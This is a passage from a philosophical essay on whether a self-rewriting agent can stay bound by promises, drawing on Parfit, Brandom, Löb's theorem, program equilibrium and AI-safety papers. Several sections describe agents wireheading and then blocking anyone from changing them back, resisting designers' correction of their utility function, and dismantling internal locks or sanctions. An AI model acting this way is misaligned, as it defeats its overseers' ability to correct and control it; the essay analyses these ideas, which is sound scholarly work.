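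The usual reply is that people cannot use an inability they caused as an excuse. Suppose a man promises to lend his neighbour his van on Saturday but sells it on Friday. Defenders of the principle that "ought" implies "can" could say that he went wrong on Friday, when he could have kept the van and the promise required him to. Others would make an exception to the principle and say that he still ought to lend the van on Saturday. The two views differ on when he goes wrong, but he is at fault on both.

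The two views can lead to different conclusions if the debtor could not have foreseen the result. If H could not have known that its rewrite would leave it unable to work, it did nothing wrong on day 10. But Roden's doubts about predicting minds from bodies would give H little excuse here, because how much weight a body can lift is a physical matter.

The debt may not depend on how this dispute turns out. A merchant whose ships have sunk cannot pay his creditors, but he still owes them money, and they may accept part of it now or all of it later. Singh argues that agents must be able to cancel some commitments because they sometimes cannot act on them. If inability alone ended a commitment, there would be nothing to cancel. H's commitment is therefore breached on day 30, and possibly earlier. English contract law, for example, lets a creditor treat a contract as broken once the other party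 has made himself unable to perform it.

By definition, H can still rewrite itself after day 10, so it could give itself strong arms again and go back to work. When H says that it cannot pay, it may mean only that it cannot pay without another rewrite, which would be a weak excuse from an agent that rewrites itself routinely. It would have a better excuse if too little time remained, or if it had lost something outside its body that it could not replace. So H can appeal to "ought implies can" less often than a human debtor can.

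### Becoming something that nobody can hold responsible

On Roden's thin account of agency, H could lose all understanding of what other people say to it and still be an agent. It might become something like a very resourceful plant, able to grow towards the light but unable to understand Mara when she asks for her money.

Mara and Tomas could not make it answerable just by agreeing to treat it as answerable. In *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, Laitinen distinguishes an individual's capacities, normative status and recognition by others. He argues that the capacities ground the basic demands about how to treat persons, and that recognition responds to those demands. Laitinen is writing about what others owe a person, but if something similar holds for what a person owes others, blame makes sense only if its target has certain capacities, which H has removed.

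The debt could still outlast them. If a woman falls into a permanent coma, others may pay her debts out of her savings, and nobody expects her to explain herself. Tomas could likewise pay 100 coins from H's purse. In Singh's scheme, the town could also delegate the debt to someone else. But if there is no purse and nobody will take on the debt, the commitment is about as empty as a commitment can be, because Mara still has a claim but nobody to press it against.

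H breached its promise of loyalty to Mara on day 10 by making itself incapable of keeping it. From then on, H has no loyalty to give her, and nobody else can be loyal to her on its behalf. If H restores itself on day 25, however, she can reasonably ask for both the loyalty and the money.

A less drastic change might also take H out of the practice. Milco's *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, a tentative blog post mainly about language models, describes several ways someone might be unable to take part in Brandom's scorekeeping. She might reject the idea that words create lasting commitments, for example, or lose every new commitment as soon as she made it. Milco concludes that such people could not be accountable for what they say. This is plausible for someone who has always been like that, because she could never have made a promise. But H was a competent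 promiser on day 0. If it later becomes unable to retain new commitments, Mara should not accept any more promises from it, but she can still hold it to the old one.

### Becoming someone else

The changes so far leave H the same agent, even if damaged. A large enough rewrite might end H and leave a different agent in its place. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) distinguishes two views of what it takes to remain the same person. On the Simple View, identity is a deep further fact that holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, it consists in bodily and psychological continuity, which come in degrees. Parfit compares a person's survival to a nation's. Someone who knows exactly what changed in England at the Norman Conquest has no further fact to learn about whether the nation survived.

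Connectedness is the relation that matters most here. It is the number and strength of direct psychological links between a person at two times, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a character trait. Continuity requires only a chain of such links. An old woman who cannot remember being ten may still be continuous with the girl she was, because on each day in between she remembered the day before.

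Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less. So if someone is only weakly connected to the self who made a promise, it is more plausible that the promise no longer binds him. Parfit says the Complex View supports this claim but does not entail it. H could not obviously solve the problem by promising on behalf of all its later selves, because Parfit finds it plausible that "I can only bind my present self". H could, however, promise to pay Mara and all *her* later selves, just as people can promise to help a third person.

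Connectedness in humans usually fades over decades, but H could lose most of its memories, intentions and traits in one night. It might therefore owe 100 coins on day 9 and nothing on day 11. A partial loss might only weaken the commitment, but it is unclear what that would mean for a debt. Mara might be entitled to 40 coins, or to all 100 but with less right to insist on them.

Parfit's best-known example is about the person who receives a promise. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he fears his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent, even if he later begs her, and to regard the man who begs as only his later self. In middle age he changes his mind and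 tells her he releases her from the promise.

Parfit points out that people can sometimes disregard a release from a promise without believing in later selves. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend may ignore his later pleas because addiction clouds his judgement. But the middle-aged Russian is clear-headed, and his wife might still think he cannot release her, because she made her promise to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists.

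On this view, H could also lose what others owe it. Suppose Tomas had promised on day 5 to mend H's roof. If the agent that wakes up on day 11 is not the one that owed Mara money, it is hard to see how Tomas could owe it the repair, unless he had also promised H's later selves. Nor could that agent release him from his promise.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the example breaks Parfit's own rule. If one self cannot bind another, the young Russian had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her promise and her marriage vows may no longer bind her. Beck adds that the husband still has many of his old memories and traits, so he should keep some power to release her. He concludes that in Parfit's world nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise. This applies especially to H, which could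 not sincerely have promised anything for day 30 if it had already planned the day 10 rewrite on day 0.

Parfit partly answers this by allowing that later selves might inherit commitments, as people might perhaps inherit their parents', though he notes that most of us do not think our children are bound by ours. But inheritance suggests a practical solution for Mara. When a debtor dies, her creditors are normally paid out of her estate before her heirs receive anything. Even if the agent of day 11 is not H, it is holding H's purse. If it keeps the coins as H's successor, it can hardly refuse to pay H's debts by claiming to have no connection to H.

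H might also rewrite itself to escape the debt. Parfit counts the link between an intention and the action that carries it out as a psychological connection. The later agent carries out H's plan when it refuses to pay, so at least one connection between them survives. One connection is not much, but it counts against the later agent's claim to have nothing to do with H.

### Who counts as the debtor

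Mara could reject Parfit's approach altogether. People hold a company to its debts even after it has replaced its managers, staff and line of business, because they have rules and records for identifying the company that borrowed the money. The town could treat H the same way and say that whatever H turns itself into owes what H owed. On this view, the social record determines who the debtor is, even if the rewritten agent has little in common with the one that made the promise.

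Perrier's preprint *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) gives a formal reason for looking outside the agent. Perrier describes a self-modifying system by three operations on its states: U updates the system, D distinguishes its features, and R produces its description of itself. A projector Π picks out the features that make it the same system. An operation X preserves Π if applying the two in either order gives the same result (XΠ = ΠX). The system has *unconditional* identity if all three operations preserve some non-trivial Π. Otherwise its identity is *supplemental*, meaning it depends on a frame that treats some structure as fixed.

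Perrier proves that if updating (U) and telling features apart (D) both preserve Π, then UD − DU must preserve it too. UD − DU measures the difference made by the order of the two operations. If a system can alter the tests it uses to tell its features apart, this difference is not zero, and a typical candidate for Π will fail the extra condition. Perrier concludes that the identity of such systems is supplemental.

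That conclusion goes beyond the proof, which makes an unconditional identity harder to find but does not rule it out. Suppose a system's states divide into two parts that none of the three operations mixes. Then all three preserve the Π that picks out one part, even if updating and telling apart interfere with each other within the parts. H might have a part like that, although it could also decide to open it to the other part. Perrier also observes, more usefully for Mara, that ordinary software already gets its identity over time from outside, through version histories, cryptographic checks and institutional records.

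An outside rule is also needed if H divides. Suppose that on day 10 H turns itself into two agents with equal claims to be H. Perrier notes that the system's own operations do not determine which branch is its successor. The town might let Mara collect from either agent, as creditors often can from business partners, but she should not collect the full debt from both and get 200 coins.

The record can be wrong, so it cannot settle everything by itself. If Tomas mistook K, the exact duplicate from the other town, for H and wrote K's name in the ledger, K would still owe nothing. On a better version of the view, the practice determines which kind of continuity matters, and the facts determine who has it. The town would do well to choose a kind that H cannot break at will. H could escape its commitment overnight if the test were shared memories, but not if it were causal history, because whatever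 H becomes on day 10 will have come from H.

Millgram (2014), in *Private persons and minimal persons*, treats a self as a kind of administrative device that marks how far demands for consistency extend, which offers a way to understand why people draw the boundaries of a self where they do. If Mara says that a bridge is safe and Tomas says that it isn't, they merely disagree, but if Mara says both, she is inconsistent and has to sort it out. Similarly, an agent might borrow money from Mara on day 0 and promise to repay her, and an agent might tell her on day 30 that it owes her nothing. If they are the same self, it has to explain the inconsistency. If they are different selves, they only disagree, and the one that promised to repay Mara is gone.

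On this approach, the town can ask which boundary would be more useful. It has good reason to count both agents as one self, since otherwise nobody could safely lend H anything. But demands for consistency are useful only if the agent can respond to them. An agent that has lost its memory of day 0 can still respond if Mara shows it the record, whereas the resourceful weed cannot.

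## What could still hold the agent to its word

If the town counts whatever H becomes as the debtor, H will probably still owe Mara 100 coins on day 30. She will then have grounds for complaint if the coins do not arrive. But she would rather have the coins, so she also needs a reason to expect H to pay.

People sometimes guarantee what they will do by making it impossible to do anything else. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story to explain precommitment, in which someone limits his own later choices because he expects to choose badly. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how such limits influence other people. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat,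 and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack.

The rope binds Ulysses by a mechanism, whereas H's promise binds H by giving it the status of a debtor. H still owes the money after breaking its promise, but a rope does nothing once someone has cut it. Until then, the rope keeps Ulysses at the mast however much he wants to leave, which a debt cannot do. Mara already has H's promise, and she would also like a mechanism that keeps H from breaking it.

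### Locks inside the agent

H might try to bind itself on day 0 by installing a lock, a part that stops it from altering whatever will lead it to pay. But the definition of hyperplasticity implies that no such lock can hold a hyperplastic agent.

1. A hyperplastic agent can alter any part of itself and still have this power afterwards.
2. The lock is a part of H.
3. So if H is hyperplastic, it can remove the lock.
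4. A lock that H can remove restrains H only for as long as H chooses to leave it in place.
5. If H cannot remove the lock, there is a part of H that it cannot alter, so H is no longer hyperplastic.

A second lock that guards the first does not help, because it is another part of H. Two locks that guard each other do not help either, because H could remove both at once.

H could still choose to stop being hyperplastic. Roden expects such agents to avoid changes that would undermine their hyperplasticity, but H might accept one if Mara offered enough in return. H would then have one fixed part, which would make it much more like an ordinary debtor.

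A lock that only delays changes, like the time lock on a bank vault, is a harder case because the definition does not mention speed. If H needed forty days to dismantle its lock, it could still eventually alter every part of itself, but the lock would hold past day 30. Roden seems to have quick changes in mind, so he would probably not call such an agent hyperplastic. If slow changes also count, a hyperplastic H could use an internal lock to secure a short promise, though not a long one.

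Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, considers a different lock, making a system feel revulsion at the thought of changing its own code. He thinks a powerful system would find a way around this if changing itself served its goals. It might build other agents to do the forbidden computations, or make its changes in a new layer on top of its code. H could delete the revulsion. Whether it would want to depends on its aims, so the revulsion adds little if H already wants to stay as it is.

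The argument does not apply to every lock outside H's body. A clamp that kept H from altering its memory would end its hyperplasticity for as long as the clamp stayed on, even if Tomas held the key. But others can lock H's coins in a strongbox that H cannot open without making H any less hyperplastic, because the strongbox does not limit H's power over its own structure.

### Keeping its present aims

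Ulysses needed a rope because he knew the song would change what he wanted. H may not need one if it wants to pay and can avoid changes that would make it stop wanting to. Omohundro argues that rational systems will usually avoid such changes. A system that loves books has a reason not to let anyone give it the goal of burning them, because its later self would then work against what it now cares about. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this goal-content integrity and argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future.

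Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will readily drop a subgoal that no longer serves its purpose. If H wants to pay Mara only because it needs her goodwill, it has no reason to keep that goal after she moves away.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each time step, their model agent acts on the world and chooses the utility function it will use at the next step, which may be its current one. A utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the weight on these scores shrinks by a factor γ with each step into the future. The agent tries to maximize the expected weighted total, which it could calculate in three ways.

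- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function that it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if no change to itself could affect how it chooses.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that whatever it turns itself into will do the choosing.

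The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing program that makes this change by exploiting a bug in its interface. After that, winning at chess adds nothing to its total, and it only needs to stop anyone from changing it back.

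The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, because it expects to behave the same way later whether or not it does, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent may also change itself, for example to compute faster. But if its first way of choosing is optimal, every later version of it will act just as well, judged by its *original* utility function. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent changes itself only if it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt and colleagues do not need this assumption.

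Suppose that on day 10 H considers a rewrite that would remove its wish to pay. On its present 0-to-10 scale, H gives 8 to paying Mara and 3 to keeping the coins. After the rewrite, it would give 0 to paying and 10 to keeping the coins. H will pay if it still has the wish on day 30, and otherwise it will not.

| Kind of agent | Score for leaving the wish alone | Score for removing it | What H does |
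|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Removes it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 3 | Leaves it alone |

A realistic H will reject a rewrite that only removes its wish, but most rewrites would have other effects. One might make H faster at its work, which adds 2 points on its present scale, but also have a 30 per cent chance of removing the wish. The expected score is 2 + (0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 3) = 8.5, which is better than 8, so H accepts the risk. It would accept any risk below 40 per cent. An agent that sincerely wants to pay might take several such chances before day 30, and Mara would probably not get her money.

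The argument also assumes that H already cares about paying. If keeping the coins scored 8 and paying scored 3, the same reasoning would lead H to protect its wish to keep them. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. Likewise, if an accident on day 9 removed H's wish to pay, H would have a reason to refuse Mara's offer to restore it.

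### What the model assumes

In the model, the agent can make any change to itself at any time and knows what each change will do. The first assumption fits a hyperplastic agent well. The second gives the agent a kind of foresight that Roden says a hyperplastic agent lacks, at least about psychological results. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to replace this second assumption with an ability to learn what self-modifications do.

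The promise to pay may require only physical foresight, but that could be very hard if H's body has twenty days of unpredictable errands before day 30. If H cannot estimate the risk, it cannot do the calculation that gave 8.5. A cautious H would then make no large changes before day 30, while a bolder one might assume that nothing would go wrong.

The model describes loyalty less well. Its utility functions depend only on what the agent does and perceives in the world, not on how it has changed itself. H could want Mara to receive 100 coins, or want to visit her when she is ill, but it could want to keep caring about her only so far as this showed in its actions. Bostrom allows that an agent can have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Someone who values being a loyal friend has a goal of this kind, and describing it would require a richer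 model.

The agent's changes to itself also cannot affect what it perceives. This excludes the case in which Mara looks inside H and treats it differently because of what she finds.

### Approving a successor

A very careful H might refuse even a small risk and rewrite itself only if it had a proof that the result would keep its promises. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a hypothetical program of this kind, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such an agent can prove.

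Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs, such as standard arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this system proves S, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that could prove this conditional for every sentence could therefore prove every sentence, including the false ones. This means a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true. It can prove the conditional only for sentences it can already prove.

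*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) shows why this makes it hard to approve a successor. Suppose H acts only if it has proved that the action is compatible with its promises, and it wants to turn itself into a faster agent that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system. H would like to reason that the successor will take only actions it has proved compatible with the promises, that whatever the system proves is true, and that the successor will therefore keep the promises. But Löb's theorem prevents H from proving the second step.

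H could get around this by proving separately that each of its successor's actions will be safe. But it would have to know all those actions in advance, and one reason to build a faster successor is that it will think of things H has not. H could also give its successor a weaker formal system, which H's own system can prove reliable. The successor would then have to give its own successor an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

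The difficulty would arise even if H left itself unchanged. The H of day 11 is a successor of the H of day 10 and will act on proofs in the same system, so H has no more proof that it can trust itself tomorrow than that it can trust its faster successor. Requiring such proof sets too high a standard, as Roden's demand for strict laws does, because people trust the judgement they will have tomorrow without having proved that it is sound.

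In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. H could be 95 per cent confident that its successor's conclusions are true, and act on that. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance, and they look for conditions under which an agent trusts its own later self.

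Their results are about "updateless" agents. Such an agent asks what it would have wanted to commit to if it had considered its present situation in advance. Suppose Mara could tell on day 0 whether H would keep its promise, and did it a favour in return only because she saw that it would. By day 30 she has already done the favour, so an H that cares only about its own gain might see no point in keeping the promise. An updateless H would see that on day 0 it would have wanted to be an agent that keeps the promise, since otherwise it would not have got the favour. It therefore keeps the promise even though nothing forces it to. But if Mara would have done the favour whatever H was like, the same reasoning gives H no reason to keep its promise.

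H could rewrite the way it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues prove that an updateless agent that chooses all its future actions together never strictly prefers to modify itself, if its success depends only on how it behaves, not on how it is built. For any plan that includes self-modifications, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without them and so does just as well. The assumption matters because if someone offered H 500 coins to delete its updateless reasoning, H might do well to accept.

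The paper treats this result as not very satisfying, since an agent that settles everything in one choice never has to trust a later self. In another version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time and can fail to cooperate with itself. For example, an agent might press a red or a green button, forget doing so, and then choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If each self expects the other to press red, both will press red and the agent will get $5. The proof that this kind of agent does not prefer to modify itself assumes that such cases do not arise. The paper calls this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and goes on to look for weaker ones.

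This failure could easily happen to H. If the H of day 10 expects the H of day 20 to spend the money on something else, it may see no point in saving for Mara. The H of day 20 may then find nothing saved and give up too.

### Deposits and reputation

Mara might prefer an arrangement that does not depend on H trusting itself. If H has 100 coins on day 0, it can give them to Tomas to pass on to Mara on day 30. After that, no change to H's body will stop the payment, provided Tomas is honest and H cannot rewrite him. This is the closest thing to Ulysses' rope, since it works whatever H wants later.

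If H does not have the money yet, it could leave something else with Tomas as a deposit. Tomas will return the deposit if H pays and keep it if H does not. Let D be what the deposit is worth to H, in coins. If Tomas never makes a mistake, paying costs H 100 coins and not paying costs it D, so H does better to pay if D is more than 100.

But Tomas may make mistakes. Let q be the chance that he keeps the deposit if H does not pay, and r the chance that he wrongly keeps it even if H does. H then expects to lose 100 + rD if it pays and qD if it does not. Payment is worthwhile if

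(q − r)D > 100.

If q is 0.9 and r is 0.1, the deposit must be worth more than 125 coins to H. If Tomas is careless and catches only 60 per cent of defaults, with r still at 0.1, it must be worth more than 200. An unreliable scorekeeper makes deposits more expensive for everyone, including honest debtors, who sometimes lose their deposits.

But the deposit's value to H can change when H does. Suppose H leaves the harness it uses to carry loads, which is worth 150 coins to H and very little to anyone else. If H rebuilds itself on day 10 and no longer carries loads, the harness becomes worthless to H, and Tomas is left with something he can't use. Mara would do better to ask for something that almost any version of H would want, such as a store of fuel. Omohundro argues that space, time, free energy and matter are useful for almost all goals, so fuel would probably still matter to H after a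 rewrite that changed most of its other aims.

A deposit of fuel also helps Mara predict H. She only needs to know that H will still want fuel on day 30 and still be able to compare two numbers, not whether it is fond of her or takes promises seriously. These are still assumptions about H's psychology, and a drastic enough rewrite could make them false, but they are much weaker than her usual guesses about what H believes and wants.

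Reputation can serve the same purpose as a deposit if H expects to keep dealing with the town. Suppose the town's trust is worth 20 coins a month to H, starting the month after day 30, and H will lose all of that trust if it defaults. If H values each month at a fraction δ of the month before, the trust is worth 20δ/(1 − δ) coins on day 30. This is more than 100 only if δ is above about 0.83. An agent that changes a lot might not be that patient. If H thinks it has a one in five chance each month of turning into something whose fortunes it does not now care about, δ can be at most 0.8. The trust is then worth at most 80 coins, so H does better to default and keep the 100.

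H could also break its promise, change its appearance and return as a stranger. If the town trusts strangers as readily as old acquaintances, H loses nothing by doing this. The town could make newcomers earn trust slowly, though this would be hard on honest ones, or it could keep track of where each agent came from.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Suppose H wants to make a deal with J, another hyperplastic agent, and neither knows anyone like Tomas. Each must choose to cooperate or cheat without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gains 3 coins, and if both cheat, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat.

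*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes how computer programs can cooperate in a dilemma like this, even if they meet only once. Each player submits a program to play for him, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise cheats. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gains 3. A player who submits anything different will be cheated by the other's program and gain at most 1, so neither player can do better by changing his program.

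Tennenholtz extended the result to games with any number of players. Suitable programs can support any outcome of the players' strategies that gives each player at least the payoff he could secure if all the others tried to minimize it. If one player submits a different program, the other players' programs detect this and punish him.

In Tennenholtz's setting, the computer runs the same text that the programs compare, but H and J can rewrite themselves after reading each other's programs. H could show J the cooperative program and then, once J has read it, rewrite itself to cheat. J would get nothing and H would get 5. J can foresee this and could do the same to H, so both will cheat and each will gain 1. Adding a line to the program that forbids later rewrites would not help, because the line would be inside the agent, which could rewrite it too.

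They could solve the problem by each giving a copy of the program to a machine that neither can alter and letting it make the exchange. But the machine would then be doing the job that Tomas did when he held the coins for Mara.

Even without later rewrites, requiring identical texts is a problem for agents that often redesign themselves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the other program to see what it does, and so treat programs that act alike the same way. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed such a program, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric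 Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited memory and computing power, and used it to show how such agents can cooperate by proving things about each other. Löb's theorem can therefore help H cooperate with J, even though it also stops H from approving its successor.

These programs would let H redesign itself in ways that do not affect how it acts, but they would not protect J if H changed how it acts after J had checked. J would be safe only if what it read also determined which rewrites H would make later, and J could work out what they would be. A complete description of H, together with everything that would happen to H in the meantime, might determine this, but J is unlikely to have either.

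### The commitment or its price

If H pays Mara only to get its fuel back, its commitment still guides it in the broad sense used so far, which includes fear of a penalty, because Tomas would not be holding the fuel if H had not made the promise. But it might be more accurate to say that H is responding to the penalty for breaking the commitment. A motorist who parks illegally whenever the fine is less than the cost of a car park responds to the parking rule in the same loose sense.

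An H that cared about its promise would act differently from one that cared only about its deposit if the deposit lost its value. Suppose that on day 10 H finds a rewrite that would let it run on sunlight. It wanted the fuel only to stay active, so the deposit is now worthless to it. An H that cared only about the deposit would make the change and keep the 100 coins. An H that cared about the promise might also make the change, because it is a great improvement, but it would still pay Mara. Similarly, if H could get its fuel back by picking the lock on Tomas's shed, only an H that cared just about the deposit would be tempted to do this instead of paying. Mara therefore has more to fear from that H as its abilities grow, because it may find it easier to get around the sanction than to pay.

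Sanctions can also give an agent a reason to change its aims. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that criminal systems might agree to include law-abiding terms in their utility functions to avoid incarceration. Bostrom similarly suggests that an agent that might otherwise miss out on good deals because nobody trusts it might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal, and let others verify that it has this goal. He adds that agents able to change their goals flexibly and transparently could use this ability to enforce deals with one another.

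H could adopt this goal on day 0 to avoid being distrusted, but afterwards it would pay Mara because it had promised to. If it judged later rewrites realistically, it would also have a reason to keep the goal even after it no longer needed the town's trust. H could make in one night a change that takes some people years. They start telling the truth because they are afraid of being caught in a lie, and eventually would not lie even if they were sure of getting away with it.

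Mara would have to verify that H had really adopted the goal and had not just built something that looked like it. For the 100 coins, she can also ask for a deposit and return it once H has kept a few promises. A deposit cannot make H loyal directly, since an agent that stays with her only to get its fuel back is not loyal. But H might make itself loyal because she will not deal with it otherwise, and that loyalty could be real even though H had a self-interested reason for adopting it.

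## Whether every agent must take part in a practice of commitments

An agent that wants to deal with Mara has a reason to become trustworthy, which an agent that never wanted to deal with anybody would lack. Suppose that L, a hyperplastic agent, has always lived alone on an island and has never made a promise or been asked for one. But L chooses its rewrites by an Agenda, and one entry is to keep the temperature of its core below 80 degrees.

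H belongs to a practice of promising only because the example assumes it. Some of Brandom's followers would say that any agent with aims belongs to some practice of commitments, because aims are subject to norms and norms are social. If they are right, L either has commitments after all or has no real aims. Roden thinks Brandom's theory gives them no good argument for their claim.

### What an aim is about

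Brandom starts from Daniel Dennett's account of belief and desire. As Roden explains it, Dennett counts anything as a believer if people can predict much of what it does by assuming that it believes and wants what it ought to, given its nature and surroundings. Frogs that catch flies and robots that find their way through mazes both qualify.

Brandom objects that someone who predicts the frog in this way must herself have thoughts about the frog. If her thoughts had content only because someone else interpreted her, that person would need an interpreter too, and so on forever. Some creatures must therefore have thoughts whose content does not come from an observer. Brandom calls this *original* intentionality (intentionality is being about something) and says the frog has only the *derived* kind. He thinks a creature has original intentionality only if it can assess its own and others' reasons.

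Davidson reached a similar view by a different argument. He held that to believe something is to hold it true, which requires some grasp of the possibility of being mistaken, and so a concept of belief. He argued that a creature could have this concept only if it shared a language with others and could attribute true and false beliefs to them. We say that a dog knows its master is home, but if its master is also the president of the bank, we have no idea how to decide whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home.

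Thompson, in *Normative Binding*, gives a more everyday example. A woman who believes that the cat is on the mat sees a black streak go out the door. She can dismiss the streak as an illusion or give up her belief about the mat, but she cannot hold that the cat is in both places. A belief compatible with everything would not commit her to anything. Thompson takes from Brandom the view that a cat in two places is ruled out by the practice of people who use the word "cat" and hold one another to what follows from it.

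Applied to L, the argument might run as follows.

1. L has an Agenda, so it has aims.
2. An aim has definite content only if some results would count as achieving it and others would not.
3. L could be wrong about which results count.
4. Only a practice in which agents hold one another to norms can supply a standard that L could get wrong.
5. So L takes part in such a practice, and has commitments.

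Step 4 is the most doubtful. A heart that stops pumping has failed at something, although nobody holds hearts responsible. Perhaps L's cooling system can fail in the same way. Brandom's followers would have to show that such failures depend on an observer's standards.

Even if the argument works, the commitments it establishes for L are rather limited. L must not count 85 degrees as below 80, but it owes nobody anything. Samuel (2022), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, describes a man who promises himself that he will smile at strangers more. If he feels grouchy and does not smile, he breaks his promise but does not wrong the stranger. H would wrong Mara in particular by not paying, so H's debt is what philosophers call a directed duty. It seems that an agent could have aims without having duties of this kind.

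Brandom could also give up step 1 and say that L, like the frog, has aims only from an observer's point of view. L would then have an Agenda only in the sense that the frog has a taste for flies, but it could still be an agent in Roden's thin sense and rewrite itself as finely as it liked. It would be a hyperplastic agent without commitments, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

### Rewriting oneself for reasons

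The philosopher Reza Negarestani offers self-revision as a different way to bring hyperplastic agents into the practice. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), he distinguishes being bound by a law from being able to acknowledge one, which he thinks only rational beings can do. He also holds that properly undertaking a commitment requires working out what else it involves and updating it accordingly, so someone who declares a commitment to humanity without ever asking what follows has said something empty.

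Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, adds that only reason can assess or revise reason, and that rational beings are obliged to keep revising, including their idea of what a human being is. The rational agency he describes need not be individual or biological. A hyperplastic agent would then look more like an unusually thorough participant in the practice of commitments than an outsider to it.

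Ray Brassier belongs to the same camp. Roden cites Brassier's *The View from Nowhere* (2011) among works that defend an ideal of rational "self-mastery". In an interview with Marshall in *nihil unbound*, Brassier praises Sellars's idea that calling someone a thinker places her in a logical space rather than describing her empirically. If Sellars is right, anyone who says that H thought about its rewrite already treats H as answerable for the rewrite.

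This fits some rewrites well. Suppose H notices that its aim of never lying conflicts with its aim of sparing Mara's feelings, and deletes the second aim. H has treated the conflict as a reason to change something. Mara could reply that the aims didn't really conflict, because H could have kept quiet about her paintings, and H could see that she was right.

L, however, may rewrite itself without acknowledging any rule. When its core runs hot, a process in L simulates 5,000 fan designs and installs the one that cools best. Natural selection also filters designs by how well they work, and it involves no acknowledgment of rules. L's process conforms to a rule, but by Negarestani's own distinction between conforming to a rule and acknowledging one, that is not enough to bring L into the space of reasons. Self-revision does so only if the agent revises itself *for* reasons, which the definition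 of hyperplasticity does not require.

Mara might also worry about a theory that says revision erodes the link between present commitments and their past. H could tell her on day 30 that its understanding of promises has changed and no longer involves paying. But Negarestani follows Brandom in holding that people must do something to resolve conflicts between their commitments, so H would need a better reason than wanting the money. Negarestani says in his introduction to *The Inhuman (shortened version)* (2022), a summary of the essay, that he now has some critical objections to it.

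### Plus and quus

Both arguments rely on Brandom's claim that social norms give thoughts their content. Roden replies that Brandom cannot explain where the norms come from. He calls this the norm-grounding problem. If norms are implicit in what people do, something about their behavior must determine which norm they are following.

The norms cannot all be explicit rules, because a person can apply a rule wrongly and would need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on. A simpler proposal, which Brandom calls regularism, is that following a norm is just behaving in a regular way. Kripke's quus, which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, is a counterexample. The table compares quus with ordinary addition and with a third rule that is like quus but has a cut-off of 58.

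| Numbers | Plus | Quus | Cut-off at 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 10 | 67 | 5 | 67 |
| 58 and 10 | 68 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose Mara has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers so far fit all three rules. If she now says that 57 and 10 make 67, she was not following quus, but she may have been following the third rule. If she then says that 58 and 10 make 68, she was not following that rule either, but she may have been following one with a cut-off at 59. However long she lives, infinitely many rules will fit all the answers she has given.

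The problem also arises outside arithmetic. Roden invents the word "shmorse", which applies to horses that someone observes before the year 30,000 and to cats that nobody observes before then. Everyone who has ever pointed at a horse and called it a horse could equally have been following the rule for "shmorse".

Brandom rejects the view that Mara's rule depends on her dispositions, such as her disposition to say 68 if asked, as well as her past answers, because it leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose Mara tends to forget to carry, and says that 38 and 47 make 75. We would say that she is adding and has got it wrong. But if her rule is to give whatever answers she is disposed to give, 75 is correct, and she could never violate the rule in the way people can violate norms.

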